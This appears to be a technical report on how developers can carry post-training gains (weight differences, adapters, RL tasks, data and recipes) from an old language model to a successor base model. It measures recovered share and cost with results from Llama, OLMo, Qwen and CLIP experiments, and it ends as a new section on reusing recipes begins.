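# Carrying post-training improvements over to the next base model

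## Post-training, successor base models and what carrying over means

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, which comes first and takes most of the computing, a neural network processes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and learns to predict the next one. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text rather than answering questions or reliably following instructions. Post-training, which is all the training that follows, turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that works through multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

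Developers also keep replacing their base models, and each new one arrives without the old one's post-training. According to *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025), developers usually repeat the process for each new version, at considerable expense. But they still have what they made for the old model, such as training examples, graded exercises, settings that worked and the weight changes themselves. An artefact is anything of this kind that could be reused. How much of the old improvement can artefacts bring to the successor, and what does reuse cost compared with doing the work again?

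Gains that a developer must rebuild for every model do not accumulate the way lasting gains do. This matters for the hypothesis of a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace without more hardware. Such a period would need improvements that build on one another.

### From base model to product

The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish everything that happens between the base model and the product. Its Olmo 3 models, released in late 2025, are small, and the larger one has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside the network). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining it on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. A shorter "midtraining" stage followed, on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics and code, and then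 a stage on long documents. The midtraining mix already contained instructions and worked reasoning, so preparation for post-training began before the base model existed. After pretraining, the developer has the weights, the data mix and the tokenizer, which is the fixed vocabulary of fragments into which the model's text is split.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The developer collects prompts with good responses, trains the model to imitate the responses, and still has the dataset afterwards. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that reasons before it answers, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.3 million examples. Each contains a reasoning trace, the written intermediate steps that lead to an answer. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated these traces.

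Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better. The same Olmo 3 model was trained on about 200,000 such pairs. *Value Drifts* (2025) describes two common ways of using them. A developer can train a separate reward model on the pairs to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the main model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It derives an implicit reward from the ratio of the model's probability of giving a response to that of a fixed reference copy, and raises that reward for the preferred response relative to the other. With either method, the pairs remain available after training, as does any reward model.

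The next stage is reinforcement learning with automatic graders. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at laboratories and start-ups in this field for the research institute Epoch AI, describe a task as a prompt with an objective, plus a grader that determines whether the model met it. The environment is the set of actions the model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. In a typical coding task, the model receives a repository with a failing test and edits the files, and the grader runs the tests. The model makes several attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to favour what the successful ones did. The environments, tasks, graders and successful attempts all remain available after the training run, and some laboratories reuse the successful attempts as examples in SFT or midtraining.

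The last layer, the scaffold or harness, involves no training. It consists of the prompts, tools and control code that turn a model into an agent. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* interprets OpenAI's Deep Research, an early agent that searches the web and writes reports, in these terms. It suggests that reinforcement learning made the individual steps more robust, while prompting and longer running times produced the long chain of work. If so, part of what users take for the model's ability comes from the scaffold, which any successor could use.

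Not every model goes through these stages in this order. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT followed by four rounds of reinforcement learning, starting with puzzles, mathematics and code and ending with chat and style. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, people who train models for reasoning or agent work often skip preference training. Olmo 3's plain chat model starts from the SFT stage of the Olmo 3 reasoning model because this improved its mathematics and code without lengthening its answers, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026).

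A post-training recipe consists of the order of the stages and their algorithms, data mixture and settings. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) treats these as coupled decisions that take considerable expert engineering, so a recipe that works has some value. The weight difference, which is the post-trained model's parameters minus the base model's, may also have value.

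### On-policy and off-policy data

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Data are on-policy if that model generated them, and off-policy if they came from another model or an earlier version of the same one. The QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 reasoning traces used to train Olmo 3 are off-policy, while the attempts Olmo 3 generates during reinforcement learning are on-policy.

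An off-policy example shows how another person or model would do the task. That person or model may be very good, but the example contains none of the learner's mistakes and may include steps the learner would hardly ever take. On-policy examples are the learner's own attempts, so they contain the habits that training needs to strengthen or remove. They take more compute, because the developer has to keep generating new ones throughout training.

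*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, illustrates this choice. Its developers considered three public preference datasets and wanted a reward that acts on the model's own responses, so they used only the prompts from one of them, HH-RLHF, without its stored responses or the judgements on them. An existing open reward model scored the new responses. Data can also be off-policy to different degrees. Common algorithms expect attempts from the current model or the one just before it, as Interconnects explains, but when a single attempt takes hours, the model has changed by the time the attempt finishes.

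When a developer changes base models, every stored response becomes off-policy, including those that were on-policy for the old model. Prompts, graders and environments contain no model's answers, so the developer can use them to generate new on-policy data with any base model. But they can still depend on the model used to develop them. Olmo 3's developers, for example, removed prompts on which the model's pass rate, the share of its attempts that the grader accepts, was already too high for it to learn much. With a weaker or stronger model, they would have kept a different set.

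### How far the successor is from the old model

A successor base model may be the same weights trained further, a similar design pretrained from scratch, or a new design with a different size, architecture or tokenizer. How post-training improvements carry over depends largely on which of these it is.

One example of a successor made by training the same weights further comes from phones. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies adapters, small sets of extra weights that are added to a frozen base model and store what has been learned about one user. When Alibaba's Qwen3-4B gave way to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the weights changed but the layers and vocabulary did not. The old adapters still loaded without errors, but mean accuracy across 19 users fell from 58.9 to 51.6 per cent on a test in which the model predicts which of 15 tags a user would give a film. *Adapt Once, Thrive with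 Updates* (Gu, Fu and colleagues) likewise reports that small fine-tuned modules often degrade substantially after a base model update.

Olmo 3 closely follows its predecessor, OLMo 2, with the same tokenizer and largely identical settings. But Ettinger and colleagues pretrained it from scratch on new data, doubled the length of text it handles during pretraining, and restricted three in four layers to a sliding window of 4,096 tokens. Because the two models were trained separately, a given position in a weight matrix may not do the same job in both, even where the matrices have the same shape.

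When the next base model has a new design, even the shapes of the weight matrices stop matching. Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers where Qwen3-1.7B has 28, three in four of its attention layers are of a new kind with different internal parts, and its vocabulary has grown from about 152,000 entries to 248,000. An adapter trained on the old model therefore can't be applied to the new one. Microsoft changed less between Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4-mini, so some of the matrices still fitted, and Chen and colleagues gained 0.3 points by copying those across.

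Artefacts made of text or code load on a successor at any of these distances, which is their great advantage over weights, but they are not necessarily useful there. Ability can also change a lot over a short distance. Lin and colleagues tested successive snapshots from one continuous path through the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score rose from 24.4 at the end of general pretraining to 64.5 partway through midtraining. A successor like that may already have much of the ability that an artefact was once needed to add.

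### The recovered share and its cost

Three scores on the same test show how well reuse has worked: the new base model without the artefact, the new base model with it, and the new base model after the developer has redone the original work on it. From these comes the recovered share:

recovered share = (score with reuse − score of new base) ÷ (score with work redone − score of new base)

In an invented example, a new base model scores 55. Reusing the earlier post-training raises its score to 75, and redoing the post-training would raise it to 80. Reuse adds 20 of the 25 points that redoing would add, so the recovered share is 80 per cent.

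Whether that is a good result depends on cost, so the share should be reported with the ratio of the cost of reuse to the cost of redoing the work. Getting four fifths of the gain for a tenth of the cost is a good bargain by most standards, but most developers would redo the work if reuse cost nine tenths as much.

The share of a gain that carries over is measured against the gain available on the *new* base, but it is easy to use a different denominator. Chen and colleagues also tested headline writing, scoring each headline by its overlap with the user's own. Their method trains a new adapter to reproduce the old personalised model's answers, and they report that it recovers 78 per cent of the *old* model's personalisation gain on one upgrade and 117 per cent on another. But retraining on the new base with the user's original headlines scored higher than the old personalised model had.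 Measured against the gain from that retraining, with the phone vendor's generic adapter as the starting point, the method recovers about 61 per cent on both upgrades.

The retraining used as the comparison must also be done well. On the film-tagging test for the upgrade from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B, the generic adapter scores 46.7, the transferred one 59.5 and a retrained one 61.2, so the transfer recovers 88 per cent of the gain from retraining over the generic adapter. The retrained adapter scored 61.2 after a search for settings that suit the new base. With the old model's settings, retraining reached only about 53.8, and the same transfer would seem to recover 180 per cent of the gain.

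*Proxy OPD* (2026) takes a training signal from a mathematics model of the older Qwen2.5 generation and reuses it on Qwen3-8B. For reference, it includes a Qwen3-8B trained with 400 steps of reinforcement learning on a single dataset. The older model was trained on several datasets with several methods, so the reference is useful but does not show what the same training would have achieved on the new base.

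Ettinger and colleagues put the training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model at about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, some 47 for pretraining and 9 for post-training. The 9 days cover running the post-training but not generating the data. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* estimates that generating synthetic data for the Olmo 3 family took about 4.9 million GPU hours, compared with roughly 1.4 million for the 56 days of training. The two counts are only loosely comparable because the GPUs were of different makes, but a developer who kept that data and repeated only the training would avoid most of the computation.

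For reinforcement learning tasks, by contrast, most of the cost is computing. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of one task at $200 to $2,000, and the pair cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company in the field, that training on one task takes about $2,400 of computing. A developer who reuses a task saves the purchase price but pays for the computing again. On these figures the cost ratio is between 55 and 92 per cent, so reuse saves less than half the original cost even if the whole gain carries over.

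Transferring earlier post-training to a new base model sometimes takes longer than retraining. In the phone experiments, the transfer took 1.05 times as long as retraining on one upgrade and 3.7 times as long on another. Its advantage is that it does not need the user's original choices, which the phone may have deleted for privacy. Without that data, retraining may be impossible, which a comparison of running times does not show. Any comparison of the two methods therefore has to state whether it measures computing, money, labour or data.

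### Retained, subsumed, lost or harmful

A gain is *retained* when the artefact still provides all or much of it on the new base. For example, Lin and colleagues retained gains in instruction following when they added the weight changes from Llama 3.0's post-training to the Llama 3.1 base model. A gain is *subsumed* when the new base already performs as well without the artefact. A gain is *lost* when the artefact adds almost nothing, although redoing the work on the new base would help. Reuse is *harmful* when the new base performs worse with the artefact than without it.

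| Outcome | Case | New base | With reuse | Work redone | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | Film tagging, old model's answers used to train Qwen3.5-2B (Chen and colleagues) | 38.9 | 56.2 | 56.7 | 97% |
| Subsumed | Sinhala fine-tuning moved from Llama 3.0 to 3.1 (Lin and colleagues) | 33.0 | 32.3 | no score | cannot be computed |
| Lost | Film tagging, partial copy of an adapter to Phi-4-mini (Chen and colleagues) | 26.3 | 26.6 | 57.2 | 1% |
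| Harmful | Mathematics tuning from an early OLMo 2 snapshot added to a later one (Lin and colleagues) | 64.5 | 27.5 | 75.7 | −330% |

(The starting point in the Qwen row includes the vendor's generic adapter; the one in the Phi row has no adapter.)

Applying the old artefact to the new model doesn't show whether a gain was subsumed or lost, because little changes in either case. Telling them apart requires the score after repeating the post-training on the new model, which is the number most often missing. In the Sinhala case, Llama 3.1 scored 33.0 before any Sinhala fine-tuning, while the older Llama model scored 29.0 after it, so the old gain was clearly subsumed. But the comparison doesn't include Llama 3.1 with new Sinhala training, which might have raised the score well above 33.

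An average score that holds up after an update can also hide changes in individual answers, which matter to a developer who sells reliability. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) point out in *MUSCLE* that users form a mental picture of what a model can do and have to revise it at each update. One way to track this is to count the answers that were right before the update and wrong after it. On the upgrade to Qwen3.5-2B, the transferred adapter and the retrained one had almost the same accuracy, but the transferred adapter got 14 per cent of the old model's right answers wrong, and the retrained one 21 per cent. The retrained adapter made up for this by correcting more of the old model's mistakes.

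### Cases that strain the measure

When a gain is subsumed, the denominator of the recovered share shrinks towards zero and the result becomes meaningless. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the new base scores 79, redoing the work gives 80 and reuse gives 79.5. The formula gives 50 per cent. Chen and colleagues ran identical retraining jobs twice, and the two runs' scores for the same user on the same test items differed by an average of 2.35 points on one upgrade and 2.99 on another. Averaging over many users reduces this variation, but a one-point denominator can easily be noise. It is then better to report the three raw scores instead of the percentage.

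A gain may be subsumed because the artefact itself was used to make the new base, which then does well without it. Successful attempts from old environments can end up in midtraining data, and Olmo 3's midtraining mix included instructions and reasoning traces by design. The artefact's contribution under the formula is then zero, even though the developer reused it one stage earlier. Only someone who knows what went into the new base can distinguish this case from one where the base improved for unrelated reasons.

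Some artefacts, such as training environments, still run with a new base model but no longer improve it. Widely used reinforcement learning algorithms compare several attempts at the same task, so a task provides no training signal if the model always passes or always fails. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding a task at a pass rate of around 70 per cent. If a stronger base model passes every attempt in an old environment, its weights do not change, even though the software and grader still work. Whether the earlier gain is subsumed or lost depends on the developer's aim. If the aim was the skill those tasks exercise, the gain is subsumed, because the new base model already has the skill. If the aim was another improvement as large as the last one, the old tasks have lost their value as training material and the developer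 needs harder ones. The recovered share is therefore well defined only once someone has specified which aim the redone work serves. Tasks the model always fails may still become useful, because training on easier tasks may bring them within reach.

Know-how is the most awkward case to measure. Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model. They still trained every stage on the larger base and searched again for good settings, because the theory of post-training does not yet predict which settings suit a given base model. The recovered share is automatically 100 per cent here, because reusing the recipe and redoing the work are the same training run, so it cannot measure what they had learned. The saving appears only in the cost ratio, and only if the denominator is what a team without the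 earlier experience would have spent. If the denominator is the experienced team's own spending, the ratio is one, which wrongly suggests that the earlier work did not help. Nobody runs a second, inexperienced team for comparison, so savings of this kind have to be estimated.

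## Adding the old model's weight changes to the new base model

The cheapest way to reuse earlier post-training is to copy what it did to the weights. A developer who has kept the old base model subtracts it from the post-trained version, weight by weight, and adds the result to the new base. Suppose a weight was 0.30 in the old base and 0.34 after post-training. If the same weight is 0.27 in the new base, it becomes 0.31. With m for a base model and m′ for its post-trained version, the calculation is:

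Δ = m′(old) − m(old)

m′(new) ≈ m(new) + Δ

This takes no training, none of the original data and almost no compute, so recovering even a modest share of the improvement would be worthwhile. The second line assumes that post-training with the same or similar data moves both base models in nearly the same direction and by nearly the same amount, which Lin and colleagues state as a hypothesis. Both models must also have the same layers, matrix shapes and vocabulary, or the subtraction and addition make no sense.

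One can check the assumption by measuring the cosine similarity between two sets of weight changes, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when their directions are unrelated. In *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Meta, which develops the Llama models, found that the weight changes of Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1 were notably similar. They attribute this to shared post-training data. They also compared Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The similarity was close to zero, although both started from the same base. The direction thus depends heavily on the training data, and the assumption is most plausible for a developer who would have repeated much the same post-training anyway.

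### From Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1

Lin and colleagues added the weight difference of Llama 3.0 8B to the Llama 3.1 8B base and compared the result with Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's post-trained version. They tested school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), school science (ARC), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and instruction following (IFEval). The last column below gives the gain that the same weight difference produced on its original base.

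| Test | Llama 3.1 base | With the 3.0 difference | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Recovered share | Gain on Llama 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 78% | +25.5 |
| MATH | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 34% | +11.5 |
| ARC | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 80% | +2.7 |
| GPQA | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 114% | +9.2 |
| MMLU | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 | −28% | −1.8 |
| IFEval | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 106% | +42.1 |

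The last column suggests that nearly all of the old model's MATH gain transferred. Post-training added 11.5 points on Llama 3.0, and its weight difference added 10.6 on Llama 3.1. The recovered share is only 34 per cent because Llama 3.1 Instruct gained 31 points from a newer and evidently better recipe.

Lin and colleagues' transfer in the opposite direction supports this reading. They added the 3.1 weight difference to the older Llama 3.0 base, and its MATH score rose from 17.3 to 44.7, while Llama 3.0 Instruct had reached only 28.8. The old base could therefore do much better at competition mathematics than it did after its own post-training, and most of the newer recipe's gain carried over. The loss on MMLU has the same kind of explanation, since the 3.0 post-training lowered that score by about the same amount on both bases. On GPQA, however, the 3.1 difference added 9.4 points to its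 own base and only 3.6 to Llama 3.0, and it isn't clear why.

Adding an old weight difference thus gives the new base the effects of the old recipe, including its weaknesses. The shares in the table are also stricter than the definition of the recovered share requires. The definition divides by the gain from repeating the 3.0 recipe on the 3.1 base, but there is no score for that, so the table divides by the gain from a better recipe.

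The method also worked for languages in which the newer model was weak. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on about 17,000 Turkish examples and added the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct. The newer model's score on a Turkish version of MMLU rose from 27.7 to 43.2, the same as the fine-tuned older model's. In Malagasy it rose from 27.6 to 32.3, slightly above the older model's 30.8. The starting scores are close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option questions, so some of the improvement may come from learning how to answer the questions at all.

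### The 95 per cent figure

Cao and colleagues applied the same formula to the 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Over twelve tests, the new base with the old weight difference reached about 95 per cent of Llama 3.1 Instruct's average score. That figure includes what the base could already do. On the eleven tests with a score for the base model, adding the weight difference recovered 88 per cent of Llama 3.1 Instruct's gain over the base.

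Even that number overstates the method's benefit. In the paper's evaluation, the Llama 3.1 70B base scored 1.3 on GSM8K, while the 8B base scored 50.0. A 70B model is unlikely to be worse at arithmetic than an 8B one, so it was probably failing to give its answers in the expected form. Much of the gain on such a test comes from learning to present an answer.

The transfer looks less impressive next to the model the developer already had. On the twelve tests, upgrading the base model hardly raised the average score until Meta redid the post-training. Llama 3.0 70B Instruct averages 76.2, the new base with the old weight difference 75.9, and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 80.1, so the old model also reaches 95 per cent of the new one's score. At 8B the transfer does slightly better than the old model, with 59.9 against 58.9, but Llama 3.1 Instruct averages 66.3.

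Cao and colleagues themselves draw a more favourable conclusion. They predict the combined model's score by taking the new base's score and adding the gain the old base got from post-training. Across more than 500 measurements at each model size, this rule explains over 99 per cent of the variation, and actual scores are about 98 per cent of those predicted. But tests differ so much in difficulty that a rough rule can fit well overall and still be far off on a particular test. For the 70B model on API-Bank, which tests calling software tools, the rule predicts 60.6, but the actual score was 82.9. On MATH it predicts 38.7, but the actual score was 49.8. The old Instruct model's own scores, 85.2 on API-Bank and 50.0 on MATH, were closer to the actual scores than the rule's predictions.

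The method is more useful when the new base has learned something the old product lacks. To test this, Cao and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 base further on a document that was not in its training data, then added Llama 3.1's existing weight difference. The resulting models correctly answered 76.7 per cent of 60 questions about the document, while the ordinary Instruct models answered none correctly. Most general scores stayed within a few points of the Instruct models', though the 8B model fell from 69.5 to 60.4 on a programming test. The experiment was small, but the use is realistic, since a company could teach a base model its private material without repeating Meta's post-training.

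Specialised training also carried over. A medical model that outside developers built from Llama 3.0 8B averaged 93.0 on six medical tests. Adding its weight difference to the Llama 3.1 base gave an average of 89.8, while the general-purpose Llama 3.0 Instruct averaged 77.5. Cao and colleagues then added half of the medical difference and half of Llama 3.1's own. The MATH score rose from 24.4 to 40.8, but the medical average dropped to 84.1. Weight differences can therefore be mixed, though each loses some of its benefit.

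### How close the two models must be

Llama 3.0 and 3.1 are only two points, and Meta has not released the training states between them. For a controlled test, Lin and colleagues treated five snapshots from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B as if they were successive releases. Snapshots 1 to 3 come from general pretraining, at 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. Snapshots 4 and 5 come from the middle and end of midtraining. They fine-tuned each snapshot on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each weight difference to every other snapshot. These are the GSM8K scores:

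| | Snapshot 1 | Snapshot 2 | Snapshot 3 | Snapshot 4 | Snapshot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Difference from 1 added | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Difference from 2 added | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| Difference from 3 added | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Difference from 4 added | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| Difference from 5 added | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
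| Fine-tuned directly | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

The effect on snapshot 5 depends on which snapshot the weight changes come from. Adding those from snapshot 4 raises its score from 65.5 to 77.1, a little above what direct fine-tuning achieves. Those from snapshot 3 recover about half of the available gain, and those from snapshots 1 and 2 ruin its performance. All four sets of changes come from the same training data and the same pretraining run.

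Lin and colleagues explain the pattern by linear mode connectivity. A model with 7 billion weights corresponds to a point in a space with 7 billion dimensions. Each point on the straight line between two such models is also a model, and the one halfway along has the average of the two for every weight. If the models all along the line work about as well as those at the ends, the two are linearly connected. In a landscape where height stands for error, they lie in the same valley, and a weight change that lowers the error of one probably lowers the error of the other too. If a ridge separates them, the same change may raise or lower the other's error.

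On this account, snapshots 1 to 3 share one valley and snapshots 4 and 5 share another. But Lin and colleagues infer this grouping from which transfers worked, and do not report the error along the lines between snapshots. Connectivity is also symmetric, so it can't alone explain why the difference from snapshot 3 helps snapshots 4 and 5 while their differences do nothing for snapshot 3. Lin and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the receiving model must already be capable enough to use the change. Their experiment can't easily separate the two conditions, because midtraining improved the model's mathematics and moved its weights at the same time.

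Whether the transfer hurts the model also depends on the test. Adding snapshot 1's weight changes to snapshot 4 cuts its GSM8K score by more than half but raises its score on 500 harder problems from 11.6 to 19.2. Lin and colleagues gave the model eight worked examples before each GSM8K question and none before the harder problems. The transfer may have helped the model set out an answer without examples while damaging its ability to follow them, but nobody has checked this.

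Instruction following transferred better than mathematics. When Lin and colleagues added the weight difference from the finished OLMo 2 7B Instruct to snapshot 3, its IFEval score rose from 15.7 to 68.3, the same 52.6-point gain as on the finished base. Its GSM8K score reached only 40.2, compared with 60.4 after direct training on mathematics.

### Using the sum as a starting point

A developer who can do some training can also fine-tune the combined model. Lin and colleagues tested this and call it transferring-then-finetuning. Snapshot 5 scored only 19.6 after the weight difference from snapshot 1 was added, but fine-tuning raised the score to 78.6, which is 3 points higher than snapshot 5 after ordinary fine-tuning. For most combinations, the final score was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, and training took fewer steps to reach it. This makes the choice of weight difference much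 less risky.

The comparison isn't quite even, though, because a recycled model had two rounds of training on the same 220,000 examples, one of them inherited through the weight difference, while the ordinary model had one. Each round covered the examples about once. Some of the advantage may come from the extra training. In a real upgrade the developer has already done the first round, so the saving is real either way, but a longer run on the new base might produce the same benefit without any transfer.

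Lin and colleagues then repeated the procedure across the whole series of snapshots, a method they call iterative recycling-then-finetuning. They fine-tuned snapshot 1, added its weight difference to snapshot 2, fine-tuned the result, and carried the new difference forward to the next snapshot. This is the closest their work comes to accumulating improvements across generations. At snapshot 3 the iterative method scored 67.0, compared with 62.7 when they carried over just one difference and fine-tuned, and 60.4 without recycling. By snapshot 5 its lead over carrying a single difference had shrunk to 0.3 points (77.5 against 77.2), which could easily be noise. The accumulated training helped while the base model was weak at mathematics but added little once midtraining had improved it.

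### Preparing adapters for an update

Gu and colleagues measured how much worse adapters perform when moved from Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, an update they describe as continued pretraining with an unchanged architecture. They used LoRA adapters, which add the product of two narrow matrices to each large weight matrix. An adapter trained for mathematics scored 81.0 on GSM8K with the old base. The same adapter scored 40.0 on the new base, while a newly trained one scored 84.9. The update from InternLM2-7B to InternLM2.5-7B had a similar effect.

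The damage varied by adapter. A programming adapter did as well on Qwen2.5 as a retrained one, scoring 75.6 against 75.0 on the HumanEval test. But a common-sense adapter fell to 18.1 on yes-or-no questions. Guessing would score around 50, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

Gu and colleagues traced the problem to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and appear to store much of a language model's knowledge. After fine-tuning, these layers behaved differently in the old and new models, while the attention layers, which relate the tokens in a text to each other, behaved similarly. An adapter that relies on where the old model stores a piece of knowledge will modify the wrong part of the updated model.

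Their remedy, Trans-PEFT, changes how the developer trains the adapter on the old base. It randomly switches off some of the units inside the feed-forward layers, and sometimes the output of a whole feed-forward layer, so that the adapter learns to depend less on any particular unit or layer. After the move to Qwen2.5, adapters trained this way scored 84.6 on GSM8K, almost level with the retrained adapter, and 79.3 on HumanEval, where they beat it. Switching off whole layers worked best at a rate of 20 per cent. At higher rates the adapter learned less during the original training.

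Training one adapter took between 14 and 24 GPU hours in these experiments, so a company that serves thousands of them could save a great deal of GPU time by not retraining them. But it has to train them with Trans-PEFT before the new base model arrives, because the method cannot repair ordinarily trained adapters. Gu and colleagues also rule out moves such as Llama 2 to Llama 3, where the developer pretrained the new model from a fresh random initialization.

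### Models trained separately

Separately trained models may use different units for the same job, because a network's units have no fixed order. Two units in a layer can be swapped, with a matching swap in the next layer's weights, without changing what the model computes. Unit 12 in the old model may therefore correspond to unit 470 in the new one, and adding the old change at position 12 would then alter the wrong unit.

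Re-basin methods search for the reordering that best aligns two models' weights. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer's attention layers contain several separate heads, and a careless reordering mixes units from different heads. The paper's method, TransFusion, first pairs whole heads from the two models by comparing properties of their weight matrices that don't depend on the order of the units. It then reorders units within each pair and applies the complete reordering to the weight difference before adding it to the new base model. A developer can find the reordering once for each pair of base models and reuse it for any number of weight differences.

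The tests used two copies of CLIP ViT-B/16, an image model, pretrained on different image collections. On photographs of house numbers, the new model started at 46.0 per cent accuracy. Plain addition lowered this by 22 points, while TransFusion raised it by 3.6. On satellite images, where the new model started at 49.0 per cent, accuracy fell by 7.6 points with plain addition and rose by 5.0 with TransFusion. The fine-tuned old model scored above 95 per cent on both tasks. If retraining would get the new model that far, TransFusion recovers only about a tenth of the gain, or less. Rinaldi and colleagues raised the improvement on both tasks to 10 points or slightly more by using ten labelled examples per class to set the strength of the change in each layer.

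Reordering still requires models of the same size. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, dropped that requirement with a method called THESEUS. They run the same inputs through both models and record the activations, the numbers that pass through each layer. For each layer they then find the rotation that best turns the old model's activations into the new model's. There is one rotation for what enters the layer, T(in), and one for what leaves it, T(out). They use both to translate the layer's weight change:

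Δ(new) = T(out)ᵀ × Δ(old) × T(in)

When the new layer is wider than the old one, the old change occupies part of it, and when the new layer is narrower, some of the change is lost. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can't magnify a badly measured direction. Less restricted ways of matching the activations did magnify such directions and sometimes made the new model much worse.

| Transfer with THESEUS | Tasks | New model before | With transfer | Fine-tuned | Recovered share |
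|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same image architecture, different pretraining | 8 image tasks | 60.3 | 75.5 | 92.3 | 47% |
| ViT-B/16 to the wider ViT-B/16+ | 8 image tasks | 58.8 | 69.5 | 90.4 | 34% |
| ViT-B/16 to the wider and deeper ViT-L/14 | 8 image tasks | 73.6 | 80.2 | 94.6 | 32% |
| T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large | 5 tasks on whether one sentence follows from another | 57.9 | 79.9 | 87.9 | 73% |

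On the pair with the same architecture, TransFusion gained only about 1 point on average, so matching activations works clearly better than matching weights. Matching activations also takes little compute. However, THESEUS needs some examples of the task (up to 1,600 images for the transfer to ViT-B/16+), and Rinaldi and colleagues used labelled validation images to choose how strongly to apply the change.

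Rinaldi and colleagues got the 73 per cent for T5, a family of older text models, by training a simple classifier on top of the frozen model with 20 batches of data. They measured the "before" score the same way. With 100 batches, the classifier reached 81.9 per cent without the transfer and 85.8 per cent with it, so the benefit fell from 22 points to 4. The transferred change is most useful when there is very little data. With plenty of data, it may still save time. On the image tasks, a model that started from the transferred weights got as far in 50 training steps as an ordinary one did in 150.

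Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, argue that the transfer requires gradients as well as activations. In plain gradient descent, each training step changes a layer's weights by the product of the activation entering the layer and the gradient at its output, which measures how the error would respond to a change there. A weight difference is the sum of many such products. Their method, BiCo, therefore finds one rotation from the input activations and another from the output gradients, using a single forward and backward pass through each model on a small set of examples.

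Son and colleagues report that BiCo consistently outperforms earlier methods, including THESEUS, on image and language tasks. Their measurements also help explain why rotation works. Two image models with different pretraining had very similarly structured representations of the same pictures, but their raw activations had almost nothing in common when compared position by position. The derivation is a simplification because most developers train with optimisers that rescale each gradient, and because Son and colleagues have to estimate the gradients at the start of training, as the later ones no longer exist.

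### From these tests to frontier post-training

The methods that work across architectures have so far transferred small, specialised skills, mostly image classification, between models far smaller than a frontier system. Frontier post-training has to produce long reasoning, programming and tool use in one model, and no weight-transfer experiment has moved all three together between separately pretrained models. For language models of current design, the good results come from simply adding the weight changes from one model to a closely related one, in models with at most 70 billion parameters.

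Frontier developers would most like evidence on the reinforcement learning stage, and Lin and colleagues provide a little. They used Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe applied to Llama 3.1 8B. They took the model's total weight change from the Llama 3.1 base after SFT, after preference training and after reinforcement learning with automatic graders, and added each to the Llama 3.0 base. GSM8K scores for the three stages were 71.8, 81.1 and 85.1 on Llama 3.0, compared with 76.2, 84.1 and 87.9 on Llama 3.1. The weight changes from reinforcement learning therefore raised the score by 4.0 points on Llama 3.0 and 3.8 on Llama 3.1. On MATH, they raised it by 1.0 point on Llama 3.1 but lowered it by half a point on Llama 3.0. These are small effects from a short run, and they don't show whether the changes from months of reinforcement learning on hard tasks would survive a new base.

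Tool use comes closest to agent work, and the results there depend on model size. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the Llama 3.1 70B base with Llama 3.0's weight difference added scored 77.7 on a function-calling test, against 77.9 for Llama 3.1 Instruct. On API-Bank it scored 82.9, against 90.0. The 8B version scored 51.9 on API-Bank, against 82.1 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Most of that gap comes from the older post-training recipe, since Llama 3.0 8B Instruct had scored 48.9. When they instead added Llama 3.1's own weight difference to the 8B base after further training on a single document, the model scored 56.5 on function calling, against 67.9 for the ordinary Instruct model. The older recipe can't explain this gap, and the base had changed very little.

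## Reusing training recipes and instruction data

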